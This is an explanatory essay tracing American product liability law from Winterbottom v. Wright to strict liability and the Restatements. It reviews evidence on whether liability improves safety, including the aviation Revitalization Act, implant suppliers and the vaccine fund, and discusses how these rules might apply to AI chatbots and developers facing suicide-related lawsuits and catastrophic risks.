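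Everyone could therefore know before an accident that Wright would owe the driver nothing, but this certainty did little for safety. The Postmaster-General could sue Wright for breaking the contract, but would have had trouble claiming for someone else's injury, so a repair that protected only drivers and passengers would have saved Wright almost nothing in damages.

American courts followed the English rule but made exceptions for especially dangerous goods, such as mislabeled poison. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court broadened the exceptions so much that they largely replaced the rule. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it properly. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that if a product would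 be dangerous when carelessly made, its manufacturer owes a duty of care to anyone it expects to use the product without further tests. He pointed out that the old rule protected only the dealer, the one person almost certain not to drive the car.

Buick now had a reason to inspect its wheels, and many more victims had a claim. But Buick would pay only if a jury later decided that it should have inspected the wheels better, which made the outcome harder to predict.

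### The reasons for strict liability

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She could not show what the bottler had done wrong. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the state's supreme court let the jury infer carelessness, because bottles do not normally explode if the bottler has been careful.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but he argued in a separate opinion that a manufacturer should pay whenever a defect in its product injures someone, however careful it was. He thought the law should place responsibility where it would "most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health", and he reasoned that manufacturers can foresee some dangers and keep others from recurring, while the public cannot. He added that an injury can ruin a victim, whereas a manufacturer can insure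 against it and spread the cost across its customers. He also argued that victims rarely know enough about a factory to prove what went wrong in it.

Only the argument about control is directly about safety investment. The insurance argument mainly concerns what happens to victims, and a fully insured manufacturer may have less reason to prevent injuries. (Spreading the cost through prices does discourage people from buying dangerous products.)

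If victims often cannot prove carelessness, products may also be less safe, because a bottler may skip tests that are worth their cost. The developer may likewise skip training if a court would notice the omission only one time in three.

### From warranties to defects

Courts first moved toward Traynor's position through contract law. Ten days after Claus Henningsen bought his wife, Helen, a new Plymouth, the steering failed and she hit a wall. The car was too damaged to show whether anyone had been careless. The sales form limited the manufacturer's promise to replacing faulty parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, and nearly every American carmaker used the same terms. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit because buyers had no chance to bargain over it. The court also let Helen sue, although she had not signed anything.

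The warranty form in Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors assigned risk in advance by contract, and it put nearly all the risk of injury on the buyer. Coase argued that private bargains can correct a bad liability rule, but this assumes that some bargaining takes place, and Henningsen could not have bought a better warranty from a competitor.

Traynor's view became California law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him in the head. His experts said the screws holding the machine's parts together were inadequate. The manufacturer argued that he had complained too late to claim under a warranty. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, replied that the manufacturer's liability did not come from a contract. The court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it sells a product expecting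 people to use it without checking for defects and a defect then injures someone.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, soon put a similar rule into section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). Restatements summarize the law, and courts often follow them although no legislature has passed them. Under section 402A, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user is liable for the resulting physical harm, even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the victim. The rule applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Most states adopted it within about a decade.

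A manufacturer could now know in advance that it would pay for injuries caused by defects, but it could not always predict what a court would call a defect.

### Where the idea came from

In *The Invention of Enterprise Liability* (1985), George Priest, a law professor at Yale, traced the intellectual history of enterprise liability, the idea that a business should bear the cost of the accidents its products cause. He argued that judges adopted it so quickly because scholars had spent three decades building the case for it. Fleming James wanted companies and their insurers to spread losses that would ruin individual victims. Friedrich Kessler argued that powerful firms imposed standard contracts on their customers, so courts need not respect those contracts. William Prosser, who led the drafting of section 402A, brought these arguments together.

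If Priest is right, the founders of strict liability were not mainly looking for the rule that would produce the most efficient level of care. Brown's model of care appeared eight years after section 402A. Courts' enthusiasm for strict liability would then be weak evidence that it makes firms invest more in safety, though the rule may still be good for safety.

In a later article, *Strict Products Liability: The Original Intent* (1989), Priest argued that the doctrine's founders had mostly been thinking of manufacturing defects, like the one in Escola's bottle, and expected courts to keep applying something close to negligence to designs and warnings. The distinction became important when plaintiffs began using strict liability against entire product lines.

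### The insurance crisis

Some courts in the late 1970s and early 1980s went further than the founders probably intended. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that this was no defense to a failure-to-warn claim, partly because making companies pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to do more safety research. Shavell's activity-level argument makes the same point about research, and *Beshada* is one of the clearest examples of a court relying on it. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the same court largely confined the ruling to its facts.

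Between about 1984 and 1986, the price of liability insurance rose sharply, and some businesses, towns and day-care centers could not get it. Priest blamed the expansion of liability in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987). When manufacturers must compensate injured customers, the price of each product includes the cost of insurance that the customer cannot decline. Priest thought this was poor insurance because it covers pain and suffering, which few people choose to insure, and costs more to run, since lawyers must establish who is liable. It also makes poorer buyers subsidize richer ones, because everyone pays the same price but a richer victim collects more for lost earnings.

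Priest attributed the shortage to wider liability, which he said made the businesses in an insurance pool more different from one another. An insurer that charges everyone the average cost of claims overcharges the safest businesses. Those businesses leave, the average rises, and the next-safest leave too, much as the harmless buyers left the market in Hay and Spier's example. Other economists gave more weight to falling interest rates and insurers' earlier losses. Those explanations better fit the crisis's sudden start and end, because liability law had been expanding for two decades.

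Priest warns against treating liability as a way to compensate everyone. His argument is weaker against liability for harm to strangers. A customer might prefer a cheaper product and separate health insurance, but the bakery in the earlier example never had the option of buying a cheaper agent.

### Why design defects brought fault back

By the 1990s, courts commonly distinguished three types of defect. The Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) adopted a separate test for each:

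- A product has a **manufacturing defect** if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was.
- A product has a **design defect** if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A product has a **warning defect** if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence made it not reasonably safe.

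A court can find a manufacturing defect by comparing a product with the maker's own plans. A design defect is in the plans themselves, so the court needs another standard. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, describes the 1998 test for designs as closer to negligence than to strict liability. The essay opens by correcting the author's earlier statement that strict liability covers both kinds of defect, an easy mistake because people still call the whole field strict liability.

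Lawsuits over table saws show what the test involves. Around 2000, an inventor developed a brake that stops a saw blade almost instantly when it touches skin. Ryobi, a large manufacturer, did not adopt it. Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw in 2005, and a Massachusetts jury awarded him $1.5 million after hearing evidence about the brake's cost and practicality. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. In *Stollings v. Ryobi*, a case about another injury the brake might have prevented, an Illinois jury sided with the company, but an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013.

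Suppose the brake adds $150 to the price of a saw, and each saw without it causes $250 of expected injuries over its life (invented figures). A saw without the brake is defective if the brake would prevent four-fifths of that harm, saving $200, but not if it would prevent only half, saving $125. Whether the manufacturer pays for injuries therefore depends on which expert the jury believes years later.

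The Restatement's supporters still preferred this to making manufacturers pay for every injury, because they thought it unfair to call a product defective if nobody could show how to make it better.

Not every state follows the 1998 test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt the 1998 test in 2015. Both states' rules matter for AI because the main chatbot cases have been in their courts.

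### Whether a chatbot is a product

These rules apply to products, while a company that provides a service is usually liable only for carelessness. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article. Software companies still sell on terms much like those in Henningsen's contract. According to Hyperdimensional, they offer their products as is and disclaim all liability, in contracts that customers cannot negotiate.

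The older cases most helpful to AI companies concern books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software might be one too. A chatbot that gives advice resembles the encyclopedia, while an agent that deletes files seems closer to the charts.

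The most important ruling on a chatbot so far came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become obsessed with its chatbots. The company argued that its app was software rather than a tangible good, but Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida let the claim proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

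Under that distinction, a missing age check counts as design. Training is harder to classify, because it determines both how a chatbot behaves and what it says. If courts treated harmful answers as expression, developers would face less risk of liability for poor alignment training than for a badly designed sign-up page.

The ruling has limited authority. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true, as The Dispatch explains, so Conway did not find that the app was defective. The case then settled, along with others in four states, before an appeals court could review it, according to Scenarica's *The Warning Label*. In February 2026, the law firm Arnold & Porter found in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* that courts had not yet adopted any general theory of duty or defect for AI.

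Social media cases have had different outcomes. In February 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed product claims against YouTube and TikTok, partly because the parents who sued had not clearly identified the product or the defect, according to the law firm Dechert. In March 2026, a jury found for the plaintiff in a case that, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, applied product liability reasoning to the design of algorithms.

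The next major test will probably come in San Francisco, where a state court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, it has also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argues more narrowly in a California case that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

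Different courts could reach different answers about the same conversations. The Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself is the subject of both a state suit over her death and a federal suit over his. Both include strict liability claims, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to put the second on hold, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). (The European Union's new product liability directive avoids the dispute by naming software as a product.)

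Plaintiffs do not always argue that ChatGPT is a product. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, accusing it of practicing law without a license, after a person used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green treats the case as an example of liability for a service.

Whether ChatGPT counts as a product may matter less for safety investment than one might expect from the arguments over it. Even if it is a product, courts would judge most claims against it by something close to negligence, because those claims concern its design. The classification would matter more in California, where OpenAI might have to justify its design, and for disclaimers, which courts are less likely to enforce when a product injures someone.

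Hyperdimensional instead proposes returning to contracts for harms short of catastrophe. AI systems would negotiate terms for each business use, with more generous cover for a florist than for a hospital, and participating AI companies would be shielded from tort claims. This would restore some of the certainty of 1842. A reader of the essay objects that the central problem is that an injured third party has no contract, which was also Winterbottom's position. The essay says the contracts could compensate third parties, but the companies negotiating them would have little reason to be generous unless the law required it.

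### What a safer design would have been

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that it may be hard to identify a reasonable alternative design for a language model. Some alternatives are easy to describe, however. According to The San Francisco Focal, one of the San Francisco suits alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, expressed suicidal thoughts. An expert could show that a version that did either of these things was feasible and estimate its cost.

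Showing that different training would have prevented the harm is much harder. The expert might have to train another model, then show that it was no worse in other ways. A competitor's model that handled the same conversation safely would be useful evidence, but no such model would exist if every developer had neglected the same research. The test for design defects could therefore lead developers to spend more on visible safeguards than on alignment training, even where the training would prevent more harm.

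Herbosch suggests getting around this by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The victim would then not need to propose a better design, and the developer's care would be no defense. But a manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans. If a developer trained its model on exactly the data it chose, every copy matches the plan, even if the data was inadequate. The idea works better for data that the developer meant to filter out but missed.

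Developers can also point to their warnings. In response to one recent claim, OpenAI said it tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance, according to Scenarica. A warning costs much less than a better model, but under the 1998 Restatement it generally does not substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted.

### Who the maker is after fine-tuning

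Deployers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data. Suppose a developer's model always prompts users for confirmation before deleting files, but stops doing so after a deployer fine-tunes it to work faster. The developer could argue that the model did not reach users "without substantial change", a condition of liability under section 402A. The deployer would be in the position of Buick, which Cardozo held responsible for the finished car although another company had made the wheel.

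The comparison with Buick is imperfect because an ordinary inspection would have revealed the bad wheel, while a deployer can test a model without finding every way it might fail. The developer may also be able to train the model to behave carefully even after fine-tuning. If any substantial change to the model excused the developer from liability, the developer would have less reason to pay for that training.

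The 1998 Restatement has a separate rule for companies that supply components. They are liable if the component itself was defective, or if they substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. Garcia also sued Google, and *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) reports that the court thought Google could be liable as a component maker. Google had allegedly given Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure and helped integrate its models into the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google replied that the companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app or any part of it.

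This rule could discourage a useful kind of safety investment. A developer that sends engineers to help a deployer add safeguards is participating in the integration. Its products might well be safer than those of a developer that only sells access, but it would have a harder time avoiding liability if something went wrong.

A supplier's knowledge can also count against it. Garcia alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to release the chatbot model itself, after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into its text. Conway held that this could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that the court could not consider, at such an early stage, evidence of anything Google had done since 2021 to correct the problem.

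## Did product liability make products safer?

American manufacturers were liable for many more injuries in the mid-1980s than in 1960. If Traynor was right that liability reduces hazards, accidents should have fallen faster as liability expanded. The law professor George Priest looked for this effect in accident statistics from the 1970s and 1980s and found no sign of it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, call the result suggestive but note that Priest's statistics covered broad categories of accidents, whether or not a product was involved. If defective products caused a tenth of all accidents and liability prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by only 2%, which would be easy to miss while cars, medicine and safety regulation were all changing.

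A sharper test needs two groups of similar products, where manufacturers stop being liable for only one group. Small aircraft have provided such a test since 1994.

### Small aircraft before the 1994 reform

General aviation is all civil flying except by airlines. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992.

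Planes can fly for decades, and a manufacturer could face a suit over any plane it had ever built. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 but kept spending almost $25 million a year on lawsuits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old plane. Beech, another large manufacturer, reviewed 203 crashes and found that federal investigators had not blamed any of them on design or manufacturing. It still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. (These are the companies' own figures, and the industry wanted Congress to act.)

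All this spending seems to have done little to improve safety. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin, in separate studies that Polinsky and Shavell cite, found that growing liability had no noticeable effect on accident rates in general aviation. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, conclude that liability made flying more dangerous. By their account, it raised the price of new planes so much that sales fell by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, and some turned to homebuilt ones, which have more accidents. Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. The actual rate fell over most of that period, from about 10 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to about 7 in 1998, so they are claiming it would have fallen further with a younger fleet.

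It is unclear how many of the lost sales were due to liability. The experts GAO consulted thought liability played a large part, but they also mentioned two recessions, the cost of owning a plane and a declining interest in flying. Prices also did not fall after Congress limited liability. The average new piston-engined plane cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, after inflation.

If liability made new AI models more expensive, some customers might stay with older models that make more mistakes, or run a free open-weight model themselves, much as some pilots turned to homebuilt planes.

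### What happened when liability ended at 18 years

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most suits against the manufacturer of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane is 18 years old. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. One of the Act's four exceptions covers written warranties that last longer. Two others protect patients on emergency medical flights and people injured by a plane while on the ground, because they had not agreed to give up their rights.

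Under the fourth exception, a manufacturer loses its protection if it hid safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1998, a 22-year-old Bell helicopter crashed after part of its tail rotor failed, killing four people. Bell had got the FAA to approve less frequent maintenance of that part without mentioning at least five military crashes involving it. A California court let the suit proceed. A similar condition in a safe harbour for AI developers would discourage them from hiding known hazards, but it would not give them a reason to look for new ones.

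*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses the Act to study how owners and pilots respond to liability. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Once the manufacturer owes nothing, the owner bears the whole loss and has more reason to take care. Normally the manufacturer would also take less care, so the accident rate could rise or fall. But the planes the Act affected had left the factory at least 18 years earlier, so their design could hardly change. Any change in their accident rate should therefore come from how owners and pilots behaved.

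Helland and Tabarrok (2008), a draft of the same article, uses data on 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 to test whether planes over 18 years old became safer after 1994 relative to younger planes. Because older planes might differ from younger ones anyway, the analysis controls for each plane's age, model, year of manufacture and type of use, and for changes that affected all planes in a given year.

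In the draft, the end of liability lowered a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. The reduction is about 13.6% in the published article, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

Several checks in the draft support the result. Planes that turned 18 after the Act had passed also became about 12% safer. The effect disappeared when the economists reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987. A comparison of only 17- and 19-year-old planes gave a reduction of about 16%, but it was too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no effect. Even the main estimate is rough, since its standard error is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 1% to a little over 20%.

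It is also unclear how many lives the change saved. The draft estimates about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year, assuming that deaths fell in proportion to accidents. But in its breakdown by severity, only minor accidents fell, and by an implausibly large amount. According to Tabarrok's summary of the published article, major accidents without a mechanical failure fell too.

### What owners and pilots did differently

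In the draft, Helland and Tabarrok measure behavior with two kinds of data. A federal survey shows how much people flew each model, but it covers only two years after the Act. Accident reports show which precautions a pilot had taken, but pilots who crash are probably less careful than most. Helland and Tabarrok therefore concentrate on the roughly 10% of accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since these should happen to careful and careless pilots alike. The last five rows of the table use those accidents.

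| Behavior | Change when liability ended |
|---|---|
| Share of flying done at night | Down by about two-thirds, from a low base |
| Share of planes still in use | Down by about 5% |
| Average hours flown | No clear change |
| Inspection within the past year | Up by 14 percentage points |
| Pilot filed a flight plan | Up by 13 points |
| Flight ended at a different airport | Up by 10 points |
| Crew wore seat belts | Up by 5 points |
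| Pilot up to date with flight reviews | No clear change |

The estimates for individual precautions do not control for the year. If all pilots were becoming more likely to wear seat belts, for example, the estimated effect of the Act would include part of that trend. A combined measure that does control for the year still shows pilots taking about 10% more of the recorded precautions.

Helland and Tabarrok (2006), a companion paper, found that a plane's chance of an accident also fell as more aircraft in the same group stopped being covered by product liability. This may be because pilots learn from others who fly the same model.

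In exchange for the extra safety, owners gave up night flights they would have enjoyed and paid for more inspections. The draft does not estimate what the lost flights were worth or how much the inspections cost. Pilots evidently still thought the reform was worth having, since Rodriguez reports that 92% of them supported it even though they were giving up their own right to sue.

### Why the study does not settle how makers respond

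Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the behavior of owners because the manufacturers had finished designing the planes long before. This makes the comparison convincing, but it also means the study cannot show whether manufacturers would design a new plane less carefully if they were not liable for it.

Even for new planes, the Act removes only part of the incentive that liability gives manufacturers to design them well. Suppose a plane flies for 40 years with the same expected damages each year, and its manufacturer discounts future costs at 5% a year. The first 18 years then account for about two-thirds of the present value of those damages, so most of the incentive remains, whereas an exemption that began on the day of sale would remove all of it.

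AI developers also keep more control over their products. The developer of a hosted model can change it every week, but might stop fixing older models if the law exempted them from liability.

With that caveat, the study is some of the best evidence that moving liability to a manufacturer can make users less careful. It fits De Chiara and colleagues' prediction that a doctor who is not liable will stop checking an AI's recommendations. If pilots took fewer precautions when they could sue, even though their own lives were at risk, an accounting firm might also take fewer when an AI agent's mistakes would mostly hurt its clients.

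The effect on AI users could also be smaller. More than two-thirds of general aviation accidents involve pilot error, so pilots can prevent many of them, whereas a user may have little control over what an AI agent does between instructions. Pilots also knew about the change in the law because their associations had campaigned for it. Most chatbot users don't know who would be liable for a chatbot's mistakes, so they can't respond to a change in liability.

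### Liability and research spending

The evidence on manufacturers mostly concerns research and patents rather than accidents. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reviews earlier work, including a 1993 study in which Viscusi and Moore compared large American firms in the 1980s. Firms that spent more on liability insurance also spent a larger share of their resources on research. This suggests that liability encourages innovation on average, perhaps because firms look for safer designs. But the study compared different firms at one time, and a drug company, for example, might have both high insurance costs and a large research budget because it makes drugs.

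Galasso and Luo found a similar pattern in 2017. When states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices. Doctors who worry about lawsuits have more reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, so reducing their liability also shrinks the market for those devices. Similarly, hospitals that are liable for an AI system's mistakes might pay more for products that catch them, even if the developer isn't liable.

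Neither study measured spending on safety itself. A research budget includes work on speed, cost and appearance, and even a patent for a safety device does not show that anyone used the device.

### Suppliers that stopped selling

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer made by DuPont, which earned only a few thousand dollars in total from jaw implants. The implants began to break apart in patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 suits against DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but it spent ten years and more than $40 million on the suits.

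DuPont responded by refusing to sell materials for any permanent implant. Other large suppliers left the market too. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the suppliers that stayed demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance or assets to honor them.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where most of the failures and lawsuits had occurred. They estimate that without the change, each narrow category of implant technology would have produced about 1.54 patents a year after 1990. The actual figure was 0.56 lower, a drop of 36%. Applications to sell high-risk implants also fell. The decline was larger among American firms than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy from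 suppliers outside the United States, so the shortage of materials was probably an important cause. Patents for the polymers themselves did not fall. Galasso and Luo reach the same conclusions in the published article (2022).

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability unless they helped design or make the implant, or their material was defective. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years. But implant makers were finding new suppliers at the same time, so the exemption may not fully explain the recovery.

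Patients may not have become less safe, because some of the missing implants might have failed as Vitek's did. Galasso and Luo do not weigh the injuries avoided against the benefits lost, but they show that a supplier may respond to liability by leaving a market instead of spending more on safety.

They name AI as a field where this could happen, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building products are small enough to go bankrupt. A developer in DuPont's position would supply one general model to thousands of deployers, some in risky fields such as medicine. As an invented example, suppose the developer expects hospitals' use of the model to lead to $2 million a year in damages and legal costs, and could halve this with $500,000 of extra safety work. If hospitals pay it $10 million a year, the safety work is worth doing. If they pay only $1 million, the developer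 loses money with or without the work, so it stops selling to hospitals unless they will pay at least $1.5 million.

The comparison probably overstates the danger of withdrawal for the main uses of AI. Implant materials were a negligible part of DuPont's business, while AI developers depend on selling access to their models. DuPont also had little ability to make Vitek's implant safer, whereas a developer can train its model to behave better. Withdrawal is more likely from small, risky markets, where it would hurt careful deployers as well as careless ones.

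Galasso and Luo's more recent *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) examined lawsuits against the device makers themselves. It found that firms, even those that had not been sued, introduced fewer new products in categories where lawsuits had occurred, but their patenting did not slow down. After a lawsuit, an AI company might likewise continue its research but reduce its activity level by releasing fewer products. Whether this improves safety depends on what the new products would have replaced. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the possibility that liability is biased against unfamiliar risks, in which case it could keep a new product off the market even when it is safer than the old one.

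### The compensation fund for childhood vaccines

In the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, Congress largely replaced lawsuits over childhood vaccines with a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. The Act also limits manufacturers' liability. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, so the Act allocates the cost of injuries almost entirely in advance.

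The tax does not depend on a manufacturer's safety record, so making a vaccine safer does not lower it. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court also held that the Act bars suits arguing that a vaccine should have had a safer design. Manufacturers' reasons to improve safety must therefore come mainly from regulators and their own reputations.

In the best-known study of the Act, Amy Finkelstein found in 2004 that three policies to increase the use of existing vaccines, including the protection from lawsuits, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. That figure does not separate the fund's effect from those of the other policies, and more trials do not necessarily mean safer vaccines. There is little direct evidence on whether the fund changed the number of injuries.

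A similar fund for AI, financed by a flat charge on every subscription, would pay the bakery promptly but give the developer no incentive to prevent the next deletion. Higher charges for developers with worse records would restore some of that incentive, if someone could measure the records fairly.

### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell draw a broad conclusion from the lack of measured safety benefits. They argue that for many widely sold products, liability to customers probably costs more than it is worth. Firms already have two other reasons to make such products safe:

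- **Customers avoid dangerous products.** Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. If customers understand that a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of injuries, they will pay for it without any help from the courts.
- **Regulators require many precautions.** The FAA, for instance, approves each aircraft's design and the way the manufacturer builds it.

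Liability makes products safer only where these two forces have not already led to a worthwhile precaution. It can also raise prices to reflect a product's risks, and it can compensate victims, though many already have insurance. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these benefits against the legal costs. For each dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

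They accept that customers often fail to notice harms that are small, rare, delayed or hard to trace. Customers can also punish a company that isn't at fault. Audi's American sales fell by 69% because of reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the evidence is far too weak to justify abandoning a whole body of law. They point out that Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies to ordinary negligence as well as strict liability, so customers could end up with fewer rights than they had after *Winterbottom v. Wright*. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much and overlook the principle that a wrongly injured person should be able to hold the manufacturer accountable. Polinsky and Shavell defend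 their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010).

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Polinsky and Shavell want evidence that the benefits are large enough to cover known legal costs, while Goldberg and Zipursky doubt that any area of law could meet such a standard. Accountability may be a good reason to keep product liability, but it does not show that liability makes firms invest more in safety. Goldberg and Zipursky are right, though, that failing to find such an effect is weak evidence that there is none, especially when the statistics are as broad as Priest's.

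The skeptical case is weaker for AI than for cars or drugs. The United States has no system for approving AI agents that is as thorough as the FAA's for aircraft. Customers hear about dramatic failures such as the one at PocketOS, but are less likely to notice an agent that makes small errors in thousands of accounts.

Polinsky and Shavell also limit their argument to harm that products do to customers. They think the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures strangers, such as fishermen whose waters an oil spill pollutes. Like the bakery, these victims aren't customers, so they can't put pressure on the firm by buying elsewhere. A law could treat customers and strangers differently, as the aviation Act does when it bars a pilot from suing over an old plane but lets a person on the ground sue.

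## What works when the harm is too large for the developer to pay?

Liability is most useful for protecting strangers, but AI could do them more harm than any developer can pay for. Noema gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and use up any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster became.

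Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe (invented figures). The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 million because it can't lose more than its assets. It could halve the risk for $50 million. This would prevent $100 million of expected harm but save the developer just $500,000, so it doesn't spend the money. Making the developer liable in advance doesn't change this, and neither does having a court assign it all of the fault afterward. Harm of this size is plausible, since Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

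Harm spread thinly over many people can also escape both approaches, even if the developer could afford to pay. If AI-written falsehoods distort an election, millions of people are slightly worse off, but nobody has an injury that a court would compensate. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that some contributions to a disaster are too remote for a lawsuit. For example, a developer might publish training details that help competitors catch up, which could lead the whole industry to hurry and take less care. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

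### Liability compared with safety regulation

Safety regulation applies before any harm occurs, so it can work even if the developer could never pay for the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability lets the firm decide what precautions to take, which is an advantage if the firm understands its activity much better than a regulator could. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, know more about their own systems than any agency does. But nobody has much data on AI catastrophes, and a government may know more than a developer about biological weapons. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies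 most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the developer couldn't pay for the harm, which is true of catastrophes but not of deleted files. It has a similar advantage when the developer might escape a lawsuit. The bakery can find out that an agent deleted its records, but the victims of an engineered virus might never learn which model helped design it.

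Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts are needed only after an accident, while a regulator has to check on firms whether or not they cause one. This advantage is probably small for frontier AI, because only a few companies train such models, and supervising them would cost little compared with the harm the models could cause.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns most of these factors into a formula. A firm that would cause harm h, has assets y and faces a suit with probability q chooses care x to minimize

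x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident. The regulator cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones, so it has to require the same care from all of them. In Shavell's numerical example, the harm varies between firms from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best regulation on its own requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better rule if used alone | Best required care if firms are also liable |
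|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

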